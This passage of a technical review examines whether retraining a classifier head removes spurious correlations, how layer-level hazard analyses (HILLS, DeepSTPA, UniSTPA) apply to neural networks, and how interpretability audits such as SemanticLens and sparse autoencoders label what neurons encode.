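Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, questioned how far a new head really removes the spurious feature. They used photos of skin lesions in which nearly half the benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin and no malignant case did. To fill the missing group, they digitally pasted patches onto malignant pictures used for retraining and testing. These were the accuracies:

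| Group | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy in the original worst group, the figure usually reported, rose by 21 points. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by 17 points, so most of the gain on pictures without patches came from calling more lesions malignant. Averaged over the two classes, accuracy on those pictures rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The original training data had more than seven benign pictures for every malignant one, so the new head may mainly have corrected a bias towards the more common class, which is still a classification failure but not the one the test was meant to detect.

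With the new head, accuracy was still much higher on pictures with a patch than on those without one, in both classes. The head may have learned to distinguish real patches from pasted ones. All the patches on malignant lesions were pasted in, while those on benign lesions were real, so this distinction would be enough to classify patched pictures well without using the lesion. If so, the balanced data had introduced a new shortcut.

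Le and colleagues looked for the cause in individual neurons, using heatmaps of the parts of a picture that activate each one. The new head gave zero weight to 96% of the neurons on average, including some that responded mainly to patches or the edges of the picture. Some of the neurons it kept responded only to the lesion, but others responded to the lesion when it was alone and to the patch when there was one. A linear head gives each neuron a single weight, so it can't keep such a neuron's response to the lesion while removing its response to the patch. Le and colleagues illustrate this with a few selected examples, and they caution that the heatmaps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not extend to other datasets.

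*Deep Attention Reweighting* by Chew and Wang (2026) traces mixed features to a step in many convolutional networks that averages each final feature map into a single number before the head. For example, if a four-cell map responds to a bird with (4, 0, 0, 0) and to water with (0, 0, 0, 4), both average to 1. The four-sign classifier described earlier avoids this because it passes every cell to the head.

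Chew and Wang measured the effect on images that each joined a digit to a CIFAR photo. They replaced either the photo or the digit with one from another image and measured how much the network's output changed. The photo accounted for 69.9% of the combined change with the original head and 81.6% with a retrained one. They then replaced the averaging step with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each position, and trained it together with a new head on balanced data. The photo's share rose to 95.2%, close to the 95.6% for a network trained without the spurious correlation.

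This supports Le and colleagues' claim that a retrained head can still be affected by the spurious feature. Accuracy on the mismatched pictures rose less than the change in reliance suggests, from 75.6% with a retrained head to 79.0% with the attention layer. On Waterbirds, Chew and Wang report a rise from 73.3% to 74.6% with a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. The attention layer was no better than a new head on coloured digits, where the core and spurious features occupy the same pixels. A team that retrains a head should also run a swap test like this one, because high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the head has stopped using the background or the patch.

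### Right inside, wrong at the output

The same distinction applies to language models. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 16 models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. Each model was given a list that paired eight nouns with eight action words, followed by 64 random tokens, and was then asked for the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs were new in every trial, so a model could not have learned the answer in training.

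For each model, they trained linear probes on a third of the trials, used another third to choose the best layer, and tested on the rest. They then looked only at the trials the model got wrong. Fourteen models made enough mistakes to measure. On those mistakes, the probe found the right word 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight words. Results for individual models ranged from below chance to 65%. The right answer was sometimes available inside the model, but in most failures the probe did not find it. The average also doesn't show for which mistakes the right answer was available.

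A probe might do this well by reading which words were in the list or which came last. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and changed only the noun in the question. In most models, the probe's answer followed the noun well above the baseline.

These results show that the information is present, but not that the model can use it. To test whether it can, Ravulapalli and colleagues shifted the model's activations away from its own answer and towards the probe's whenever the two disagreed, then ran the remaining layers. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 17 points on average. In Pythia-1.4B it rose from 32% to 75%. Random shifts of the same size corrected far fewer mistakes.

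DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B was an exception and improved by only 4 points. Even a shift towards the known correct answer repaired just 18% of its mistakes. A better probe would not have helped much, because changing the activations at that layer had little influence on the output. The intervention also did harm where the probe was wrong, and in the worst case it made 36% of the correct answers wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues report that in two other studies, one on a clinical task, similar interventions failed to correct errors that probes had detected. Their own task is artificial and has one-word answers, and the failing stage consists of several transformer layers instead of a single classifier head.

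### The suspicion that the test needs

Retraining a head takes minutes, but the balanced pictures are harder to get, because someone has to suspect the spurious feature and then label pictures for it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that such labels are rarely available in practice. They tried to get the labels with a tool that groups pictures by the regions that influenced the network's decision. The tool had difficulty with complex features and very small groups, the cases where a team would need it most.

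The smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set. If only 56 training pictures show one of the mismatches, a set with four equal groups has 224 pictures, too few to train a head with thousands of weights reliably. A new head may then fail even though the features are sound, and the team would wrongly blame the extractor. Additional spurious features make the smallest group even smaller. If two spurious features each match the label in 95% of pictures, independently of each other, both fail to match in only 0.25%, or about 12 pictures in a dataset the size of Waterbirds.

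Some methods reduce the need for labels. Hill and colleagues examined one that gives more weight to held-out pictures the original network gets wrong, and concluded that it works by balancing the groups indirectly. This method works only if the data already contain exceptions. The method that did best in Delzer and Bender's comparison can create them. It alters pictures until the network changes its answer, and a human expert or another model judges whether the correct label has changed too. If the network changes its diagnosis when only the ink around a skin lesion changes, the expert can discover the shortcut without having suspected it. But someone still has to examine the altered pictures, and the image generator has to be able to make the change that exposes the shortcut.

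## Hazard worksheets for the inside of a network

Retraining the head can confirm a suspected problem, but someone has to suspect it first. Hazard worksheets are a way to identify possible problems. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have extended these worksheets from vehicles and development processes to the inside of trained networks.

### Layers as nodes

HILLS, the method that Qi and colleagues applied to the underwater vehicle, does this at the lowest of its three levels. Each node is a single layer in networks of up to five layers and a block of layers in larger ones. They also added the guide words "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable" to the traditional ones.

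To illustrate, here is how a team could apply the new words to the second convolution of the four-sign classifier. The rows are an invented example and do not come from HILLS:

| Guide word | Deviation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | A filter for octagon corners also responds to leaves | Study the pictures that activate the filter |
| Invalid | A feature map contains a value that is not a number | Test every value automatically |
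| Incomplete | The stride is too coarse for the white bar on a distant no-entry sign | Calculate the bar's size in pixels |
| Perturbed | A small sticker on the sign changes most of the maps | Compare pictures with and without stickers |
| Incapable | No filter covers enough of the picture to detect a whole octagon | Calculate the patch each filter covers |

The last row follows from the width of the input region that each layer's outputs depend on. A filter in the first convolution covers 3 pixels per side. Pooling combines two neighbouring positions, which widens the region to 4 pixels. If the second convolution also uses 3 × 3 filters, it combines three positions 2 pixels apart, which widens the region to 8. Because this convolution has stride 2, its neighbouring outputs lie 4 pixels apart, so the last pooling step widens the region to 12. No number in the feature vector can therefore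 depend on the whole outline of a stop sign 40 pixels wide. Only the head can combine the extractor's corners and edges into that outline.

A team can fill in the rows on invalid values, stride and patch size before anyone trains the network, because it knows what the right answer would be. The row on wrong features has to wait until after training, because nobody decided in advance what each filter should detect. The team first has to find out what a filter does. If it detects corners, for example, the team then has to decide whether a response to leaves is a deviation or a harmless side effect.

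Qi and colleagues print only part of their inner-level worksheet. The printed rows cover feature extraction but not unreliable classification, the other failure in their argument. This is unfortunate because the classification head has a much clearer design intent than any earlier layer. It should choose the right class, with a confidence that matches how often it is right.

### Linking the levels with probabilities

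Qi and colleagues connect the three levels with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Some invented numbers for the underwater vehicle show how it works. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the training data contain many wrong labels. If they do, there is a 30% chance that the extractor represents the dock poorly, and if they don't, the chance is 5%. An extractor with poor features makes the vehicle miss the dock on 40% of approaches, and one with good features on 2%. Then

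P(poor features) = 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 7.5%

P(miss) = 0.075 × 0.4 + 0.925 × 0.02 ≈ 4.9%.

The same numbers also help identify the likely cause of a miss. Cases with poor features contribute 3 of the 4.85 percentage points of miss probability, so observing a single miss raises the probability of poor features from 7.5% to 62%.

The inner-level node also changes the estimate for repeated failures. If misses were independent, the vehicle would miss twice in a row about 0.24% of the time (4.85% of 4.85%). But the vehicle uses the same extractor on both approaches. If feature quality stays the same across the two approaches and misses are otherwise independent, the probability of two misses in a row is 0.075 × 0.4² + 0.925 × 0.02² ≈ 1.2%, about five times as high. Without this node, a safety plan that relies on a second attempt would be too optimistic.

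The network's probabilities are hard to obtain. A valve manufacturer can count how many valves stick, but there is no comparable record of how often labelling mistakes lead to poor features. The result can also depend heavily on a guessed probability. A single miss raises the probability of poor features to 62% if the vehicle misses the dock on 2% of approaches with good features, but only to 35% if it misses on 6%. Unless the team can measure the probabilities, the network is more useful for comparing assumptions than for estimating risk.

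### From a missing brake command to a stride

DeepSTPA, which Qi, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from unsafe commands instead of guide words. They developed it because their survey of STPA studies had found none that looked inside a component. DeepSTPA adds the stages of development to the control loops of ordinary STPA and then models what the network's layers do.

The DeepSTPA case study is an automatic emergency braking system. In one unsafe situation, the system gives no correct action signal, so the car doesn't brake as it should. Ordinary STPA would trace this only as far as the ML component. DeepSTPA also covers the inside of the component and identifies two kinds of cause there: a stride or kernel (filter) that is too large, and an error in the Q-values.

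The stride is a convincing cause, since coarse sampling can lose small objects through aliasing, and a team can check it with simple arithmetic.

A large kernel is a weaker explanation. An 11 × 11 filter can do everything a 3 × 3 filter can, because training can set its outer weights to zero. With a stride of 2, a larger kernel also covers the picture better: a 1 × 1 filter ignores three out of every four pixels, while neighbouring 3 × 3 filters overlap and miss none. Large kernels have other drawbacks. On a colour picture, an 11 × 11 filter has 363 weights instead of 27, so it needs more computation and may fit accidental details of the training pictures. Without a border of zeros, it also shrinks a 64-pixel map to 54 pixels. But these drawbacks don't mean that a large kernel by itself discards the features of an obstacle, and a team that reduced the kernel and left the stride alone could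 make the problem worse.

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of labels. A Q-value is its estimate of the total future reward that will follow an action, and the controller chooses the action with the highest Q-value. If braking is really worth 10 and coasting 9, but the network overestimates coasting by 1.5, the car coasts. Calling this a "Q-value error" therefore adds little to saying that the controller chose the wrong action. To explain the failure further, a team would have to find out whether the features lacked the obstacle or the last layers computed poor Q-values from good features. The same question arises for a classifier, and a retrained output layer could help to answer it in both cases.

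### Modules instead of layers

Later work has mostly divided networks into larger pieces. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed an end-to-end system for motorway driving, which is trained as a whole, from sensor data to driving commands. Unlike some end-to-end systems, which are a single undivided model, this one has separate modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, with explicit interfaces between them.

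One worksheet entry concerns debris and lost cargo on the road, which the perception module may fail to detect. The listed causes are too few examples in the training data, poor labelling of small objects, and a network architecture that is bad at extracting the features of small moving targets. The safety requirements are a dedicated dataset with labelling standards and an architecture that extracts features at several scales. This is a plausible extraction failure, and the architectural requirement addresses it more directly than a general instruction to improve accuracy would.

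Kou and colleagues describe their analysis as reaching the model's internal layers, but it mostly goes no deeper than the modules. Only three of the 20 causes they print concern how the model is built: the perception architecture, a planning model too simple to capture the first signs of a lane change, and delays between modules. Most of the others concern scenarios, data, validation or deployment. The worksheet lists even the missed debris as a faulty result of the action "perception module training", so this entry is largely about the development process, although it names a module.

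They conclude that traditional STPA would have missed most of their unsafe actions. This is true almost by definition, because 11 of the 14 actions in their table occur before deployment and the traditional analysis they compare against covers only the car in operation. The comparison doesn't show that an experienced team would have missed the three entries about individual modules.

*AV-SLAF* (Lyu, Kou and colleagues, 2025) added models of the algorithms inside each module to an STPA of autonomous vehicles in ports. It paired each performance limitation, or thing the algorithm does badly, with a triggering condition that exposes it. The case study produced 84 pairs and part of a cause tree for the planning and control module. A pair is more specific than "incomplete data" because it names a circumstance that someone can test. However, planning software often contains steps that engineers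 wrote, and the purpose of such a step is easier to state than that of a learned layer.

Other engineers have not extended their analysis to the inside of the network. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts FMEA to AI with four levels, from technical components up to networks of several AI agents and their governance. A component at the lowest level is a whole model, a data pipeline or the infrastructure that runs them. The paper lists shortcut learning and miscalibration as model failures but does not assign either to an extractor or a head. This level of detail may be sensible for an AI agent that can use tools and act on outside systems, because many of the failures the paper describes arise from permissions, memory and missing checks around the model.

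### Phases of a mission

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) divides the analysis by phases of the agent's mission instead of by parts of its network. It argues that the control logic of an agent trained by reinforcement learning is spread across the network, so nobody can isolate the part that produces a particular action. For a delivery drone, the phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Each phase has a clear purpose, and engineers can test it with wind, sensor noise and other disturbances.

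In simulation, the drone succeeded on all 20 flights past a single tree without wind. Its success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed most of the failures to evasive manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong, and proposed training with more wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles.

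They also concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second, which the results hardly support. If the 95% also comes from 20 flights, one flight failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate of more than 20%. Even without wind, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which was the first hazard on their list.

Dividing the task into phases still has an advantage over dividing the network into layers, because the team can state what should happen in each phase and observe whether it does. It is much less helpful for finding the cause of a failure. The tests show that wind leads to badly judged manoeuvres, but not whether the network fails to detect the drift or detects it and responds badly. Even this approach can use a little internal evidence, since one suggested way to find the phases is to group situations in which the network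 has similar activations.

### Counting hits and misses

There is little evidence on whether layer-level worksheets work. Qi, Dong and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA in a table of their own qualitative ratings, in which DeepSTPA finds more but takes more time and money. Kou and colleagues made a similar comparison for UniSTPA, rating its handling of learning-based systems as "strong" and that of STPA as "moderate". The cost of ordinary STPA is low in one table and high in the other. Neither rating is based on a common unit such as hours per hazard, so the tables can't show whether the additional findings are worth the additional work.

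Many of the entries are also general tuning advice, such as changing the stride, improving the architecture or adjusting the loss function. A machine learning engineer would consider these changes for almost any network that performed badly. An entry becomes useful for safety when it contains a prediction that could be wrong, such as "this detector will miss debris less than 12 pixels wide".

Evidence is also scarce for analyses of whole AI systems. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to the development and operation of AI, describes "surprisingly minimal empirical effort" to develop and examine such methods at the system level. It found that an STPA-based analysis could identify potential sources of harm in both, but these remain predictions until someone checks them.

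The closest thing to a check comes from an older HAZOP of computer vision. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues modelled vision as a flow of information from light sources through a medium, such as air or water, to objects, a camera and an algorithm. They divided this chain into seven locations with 52 parameters and combined each parameter with 17 guide words. For example, "no" applied to reflected light gives a surface that reflects none. At least three people worked on each location, and the work took a year. The 884 combinations produced 947 meaningful entries, because one combination can have several meanings.

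They then looked for these hazards in existing test pictures for stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras. Six algorithms performed clearly worse at the hazards than on average. The worksheet had therefore identified situations that are difficult in practice, which is more than the qualitative tables show. But the comparison doesn't measure how many difficult situations the list left out. It also provides little evidence about the inside of a network, since the entire algorithm is only one of the seven locations.

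A similar test for layers would be easy to design. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2021) applied signal detection theory to STPA and two other methods that analyse whole systems. It counted a prediction that matched a reference list as a hit, an unmatched prediction as a false alarm, and a listed item that nobody predicted as a miss. The study also examined whether the same person got the same results when repeating an analysis.

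For the inside of a network, one team would complete the worksheet before seeing any test results, and another would collect failures and locate them by retraining heads and using probes. Suppose the worksheet has 40 entries, the second team finds 20 distinct failures, and 12 of them match an entry. The worksheet has a hit rate of 60%, with up to 28 false alarms. The teams would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a match, because an entry such as "incomplete data" would match all 20 failures. They should also ask engineers who know the network to predict its failures without guide words, to check whether the worksheet's hits are due to the first team's experience. No study of this kind seems to have measured how well HILLS, DeepSTPA or UniSTPA predicts failures inside a network.

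Some researchers have worked in the opposite direction, from errors to causes. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) collected pictures that a network had got wrong. For each picture, they calculated how much every neuron had contributed to the output, and they used an algorithm to group pictures with similar patterns of contributions. An engineer can look through a group and work out what its pictures have in common. Fahmy and colleagues report that, in networks for cars, the method found all the distinct root causes of the errors.

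Grouping the network's errors avoids the problem of missing design intent, since nobody has to say in advance what a neuron should do. It also gives a team a small number of groups to study instead of a list of every imaginable deviation. However, it can only find problems that have already produced errors. If the data contain no stop sign on a treeless street, there will be no errors on one to group. A worksheet, by contrast, can in principle include situations that nobody has photographed yet.

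### Whether a layer is a part

Layer-level worksheets assume that a layer or block is a part in the engineering sense. The shutdown valve has three properties of such a part. It has a stated function, to close within 15 seconds. It has a narrow interface, made up of an inlet pipe, an outlet pipe and a command cable. It can also fail separately, so engineers can identify and replace a broken valve without redesigning the plant.

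A convolution has no stated function beyond helping the network reach the right output. Looking at single neurons doesn't necessarily help, because a network can distribute a feature over several of them. Suppose two neurons have the activations

u₁ = octagon + red

u₂ = octagon − red + 1,

where "octagon" and "red" are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The next layer can recover both features exactly, since (u₁ + u₂ − 1)/2 gives "octagon" and (u₁ − u₂ + 1)/2 gives "red". Yet neither neuron is an octagon detector or a red detector. If u₁ stays at 0 for a red octagon, both recovered values fall from 1 to 0. A worksheet with one function per neuron would have no correct entry for either of them.

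The interface is also wide. In the four-sign classifier, 16,384 numbers pass from the first pooling step to the second convolution, and they have no fixed units. As with the feature vector, a team could multiply a ReLU neuron's activation by ten and divide the weights that follow it by ten without changing any output. The guide words "more" and "less" work for a pipe because its flow is measured in fixed units, such as litres per second. But a team can't tell whether an activation of 10 is too high without looking at the weights that follow it.

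Separate failure is the hardest mark to judge, because training adjusts all the layers together and each comes to depend on what the others do. For example, suppose a network has only two weights, multiplies its input by u and then by v, and should multiply it by 6 overall. One trained copy has u = 2 and v = 3, and another has u = −1 and v = −6, so both are correct. But u from the first copy and v from the second multiply the input by −12, so two unchanged layers from working networks can make a broken one. And if a copy has u = 2 and v = 2, neither weight can be singled out as faulty, since changing either one to 3 repairs the network. Tsoy and Konstantinov's bird photos were a realistic case, where either a new head or a better extractor reduced the extra error.

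Redundancy can hide a hazard from an analysis that considers one failure at a time. Suppose two neurons both detect octagons, with outputs u₁ and u₂, and the score for "stop sign" is 3u₁ + 3u₂ − 2, where a positive score means a stop sign. When both neurons output 1, an octagon scores 4. If one fails and outputs 0, the score is 1 and the label is still right, so an FMEA of single failures would rate each neuron as harmless. If both fail, the score is −2 and the car misses the sign. Aircraft designers know which parts to analyse together because they chose which ones would be redundant. Nobody chooses the redundant neurons in a network, and a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 2.1 million pairs.

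Many large networks also have residual connections, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output:

x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l).

Here x_l is the input to block l, and F_l is what the block calculates from it. In a simple chain of layers, a block that outputs only zeros cuts off all information about the picture. With a residual connection, x_l still reaches the next block, so the same deviation may do little damage. This makes failures more separable, but residual connections also widen the interface, because each block receives the accumulated results of all the earlier ones. Information can pass through or around each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 routes from input to output. An analyst tracing an effect upwards, as FMEA requires, therefore has no single route to follow.

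Hardware faults are easier to assign to a layer. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) measured how much accuracy networks lose when faults occur in individual layers during operation. Only a few layers caused a large drop, and their positions differed between architectures, so depth alone did not determine which layers were vulnerable. Engineers can use these measurements to decide which layers to protect. The experiment works because a hardware fault has a location and a correct earlier state. For example, a fault might change a weight from 0.01 to an enormous value. A network that has learned the wrong thing has no earlier correct state to compare each layer against.

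The marks therefore apply unevenly across the things that these methods treat as nodes:

| Node | Stated function | Narrow interface | Separate failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perception module of a driving system | Yes, such as detecting obstacles | Partly, if engineers define its outputs | Partly, because of joint training |
| Classifier head | Yes | Few outputs, but many inputs | Often, and retraining can test it |
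| Single convolution | No | No | For hardware faults, but seldom for learned ones |
| Residual block | No | No | Partly, since information can bypass it |

Of the nodes inside an image classifier, the classifier head is the closest to a real part, which makes the missing rows on classification in HILLS more regrettable. This also suggests that Qi and colleagues were reasonable to separate extraction from classification, though dividing the extractor further into layers is harder to justify.

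A convolution still has attributes that suit a worksheet, because developers choose its stride, padding and filter size. They can state what these must achieve, such as preserving a sign 12 pixels wide, and check for deviations with arithmetic or a simple test. Training determines what the filters detect, so a team has to discover this before it can list deviations. Retraining can also invalidate a row about what a filter detects, whereas a row about the stride remains valid until someone changes the architecture. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model and retesting whatever it affects, which could mean starting a worksheet on learned features again after each retraining.

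## Auditing what neurons and features encode

Interpretability research studies what a trained model's internal parts represent and how they affect its output, so it can supply the evidence about learned filters that a hazard worksheet lacks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduced SemanticLens, which identifies what each neuron in a trained network responds to, so that an auditor can compare this with what the classifier ought to use.

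### How SemanticLens describes a neuron

In a convolutional network, a "neuron" in this sense is a whole feature map, such as one of the 2,048 in the last block of ResNet-50. The audit has five steps:

1. Run a large set of pictures through the classifier and keep the 30 that activate the neuron most. Crop each one to the region that caused the activation.
2. Pass the crops through CLIP, a model that has learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its description similar vectors. Average the 30 vectors into one, ϑ.
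3. List the concepts that a class should depend on, such as "curved horns" for an ox, and the ones it should not, such as "palm tree". CLIP turns each phrase into a vector t.
4. Calculate how well the neuron matches each list.
5. Trace the class score back through the network to measure the neuron's relevance, which is its share of the score.

The match in step 4 is the highest value that any phrase on the list reaches in

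a = cos(t, ϑ) − cos(t₀, ϑ),

where t₀ is the vector for an empty phrase. To take some invented numbers, suppose a neuron's vector has a cosine of 0.27 with "palm tree", 0.18 with "curved horns" and 0.21 with the empty phrase, and no other phrase comes closer. The neuron scores 0.06 on the spurious list and −0.03 on the valid one. If its relevance for "ox" is also high, the classifier probably uses palm trees to recognise oxen. When a neuron matches neither list, a person has to look at its pictures.

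### Oxen, carts and palm trees

Dreyer and colleagues audited the class "ox" in ResNet50v2, a version of ResNet-50 trained for longer than the original. Some of the neurons relevant to the class matched valid concepts such as curved horns and short, rough fur. Others responded to carts, palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, which often appear in the training pictures of oxen.

They then tested whether these neurons affect classification, using generated pictures that contained the spurious features but no ox. When the generated picture had only one feature, such as a palm tree, the classifier gave a real ox picture a higher "ox" score more than 98% of the time. This rate fell to 91% when the generated picture showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of these pictures. The classifier therefore relies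 on the surroundings, but it usually takes several cues together to mislead it.

A comparison with another network, VGG-16, gives better evidence that the labels are meaningful. The audit had found relevant palm-tree neurons in the ResNet but not in VGG-16. As this finding predicted, the ResNet reacted much more strongly than VGG-16 when the generated pictures showed palm trees instead of savanna behind the cart. Most of the layer-level worksheets lack such a specific, refutable prediction.

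The audit can also help distinguish extraction failures from classification failures. The ResNet has neurons for horns and fur, so its use of palm trees looks like a classification failure, and retraining the head would help confirm this. Dreyer and colleagues found no neuron for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and suggest that more training data might help. This could be an extraction failure, but several neurons may represent a breed jointly even if none matches it alone, so a team would need a probe to establish that the information is missing.

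In a further audit of 26 ImageNet classes, none relied on valid concepts alone. The relevant neurons included one for snow in the class "shovel", one for children in "screwdriver" and one for Black people in "steel drum". These examples are convincing, but the overall result depends heavily on the lists, which contain about 15 phrases per class. A neuron can fail to match because whoever wrote the list forgot a valid feature. The lists are also generous in places. The valid concepts for "red fox" include "running through snow", which another auditor might call background.

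### Pruning and retraining a skin-cancer model

Dreyer and colleagues audited and then tried to repair a VGG-16 that they had trained to distinguish melanoma from other skin conditions, using a public collection of 25,331 skin photos. They based their list of valid concepts on the rule that dermatologists use to spot melanoma, which covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time. The network had neurons for some of these signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion. It also had neurons for rulers, plasters and red skin. Plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "other", and rulers counted slightly towards melanoma.

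They tried two repairs. First, they pruned (switched off) the 40 neurons they had labelled as spurious, out of 512 in the layer before the output. Separately, they removed the training pictures with these artefacts, pasted artefacts at random onto the rest so that a plaster no longer predicted the diagnosis, and retrained the network. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on pictures without artefacts, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

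The difference between pruning and retraining appeared when they added artefacts to the test pictures. After pruning, the network was almost as sensitive to all three artefacts as before, and a red tint still lowered accuracy on the non-melanoma pictures by more than 20 points. Retraining made the network much less sensitive to all three.

The red tint made the pruned network mistake many more harmless pictures for melanoma. This was unexpected because, according to the audit, red skin counted towards "other", so the tint should have made the network answer "other" more often. The tint covers the lesion as well as the skin around it, so it probably affects many neurons besides the ones labelled "red skin".

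Pruning can also fail when many neurons each carry a little of the same information. Suppose redness changes a score by 0.5 through one labelled neuron and by 0.02 through each of 100 others. Pruning the labelled neuron removes only 0.5 of the total effect of 2.5. The relevance threshold makes the weaker neurons easy to miss. In the "ox" audit, Dreyer and colleagues left out every neuron whose relevance stayed below 2.8% on all the test pictures. The most relevant neuron in the ResNet reached 60.8%, but none in VGG-16 exceeded 8.0%, so the decision in VGG-16 is spread over many more neurons.

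Finding a part that responds to a ruler therefore does not by itself remove the network's reliance on rulers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives two general reasons for this. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, and several features can seem to cause the same behaviour, with no principled way to tell which one really does.

The audit still helped with the repair that worked, which was a change to the training data. The pictures that most activated the ruler and plaster neurons helped the researchers find what to change.

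### Neurons with several meanings

The method works best if each neuron responds to one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the original ResNet-50 responds to a spotted texture that the network uses to recognise both burritos and German Shorthaired Pointers. If half of a neuron's 30 pictures show plasters and half show lesions, the average vector lies between the two and may match neither phrase well. But if 28 show lesions and two show plasters, the neuron will probably get a valid label and pass the audit. Dreyer and colleagues found many polysemantic neurons in VGG-16, and by their measures, vision transformers were also harder to interpret than ResNets.

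Sparse dictionary methods try to solve this by looking for directions in the activations instead of single neurons. The most common one, the sparse autoencoder, approximates a list of activations h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_m v_m + b.

The v's and b are the same for every picture, and each z measures how strongly its direction is present. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|), which keeps most of the z's at zero.

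The two neurons from the discussion of worksheets, u₁ = octagon + red and u₂ = octagon − red + 1, show what this can achieve. Together, their activations are

(u₁, u₂) = octagon · (1, 1) + red · (1, −1) + (0, 1).

A dictionary with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) would separate the two features exactly.

But training may not find these directions. For a red octagon, the two features add up to (2, 0). If all directions have length 1, the penalty for describing this with the two features is 2√2 ≈ 2.83, while the penalty for using a single "red octagon" direction is only 2. A dictionary with room for a third direction may therefore learn the combination, even though the network represents shape and colour separately.

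In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. On activations from real models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns were fixed at random. The random versions scored about as well for interpretability (0.87, compared with 0.90) and for targeted changes to a model's behaviour (0.73, compared with 0.72). A high score on the usual tests is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses, though these results don't show that trained autoencoders are worthless.

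The number of features also makes auditing difficult. According to *DECODE* (2026), sparse autoencoders typically learn between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and may split one concept between two of them without a clear boundary. An auditor who removes one feature for "plaster" may leave the other in place.

### Plausible labels that are wrong

A label can fit the pictures that activate a neuron most but still describe the neuron poorly. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with a neuron that responds only to pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active for the dogs and the cat. If an auditor looks only at those three, "animal" fits as well as "pet". Only the other three pictures show that "animal" is too broad, because they contain animals that don't activate the neuron.

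A better score divides the number of pictures where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. "Pet" then scores 3/3 = 1, "dog" 2/3 and "animal" 3/6 = 0.5. Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 ways to score a label. A good measure should give a lower score if someone randomly deletes half the correct concept labels or adds many wrong ones. Only five passed both tests.

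SemanticLens chooses its labels from the most activating pictures alone, so it is open to the same mistake. Dreyer and colleagues checked its labels separately by generating 40 pictures of each concept and measuring how strongly they activated the neuron. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the neuron more than those of any other label, and 0 if they activate it least. These are the average scores in the four blocks of ResNet50v2 for one broad set of labels, which included colours, textures and parts of objects:

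| Block | Random labels | SemanticLens labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Third | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Last | 0.09 | 0.45 |

In the last block, the labels are far better than random ones, and the score rises to 0.75 when ImageNet class names are used as labels. In the first two blocks, the labels are barely better than random, possibly because the available phrases don't suit what early neurons detect. SemanticLens is therefore much more informative about the features that reach the head than about the early layers, where a network may already have lost a small object.

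Sparse features have similar problems. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that the pictures that activate a feature most explain it well only if the feature responds to a particular place in the picture, and that some features in vision models don't respond this way.

### Concepts that nobody listed

An audit against a list seems to require the same foresight as a worksheet, since the list of spurious concepts won't include palm trees if nobody thinks of them. SemanticLens partly makes up for such omissions, because a relevant neuron that matches neither list is a warning. Researchers found the palm trees, watermarks and Indian people in the "ox" audit by looking through these unmatched neurons. A person still has to recognise what the pictures have in common, but studying a few dozen neurons is much easier than imagining everything that might correlate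 with oxen.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to CLIP itself, using a dictionary of 30,000 features. They estimated each feature's relevance by multiplying its activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, then searched for highly relevant features that matched no label well. They found hundreds of surprising features, including some linked to words with two meanings, text inside pictures and artefacts of the training data.

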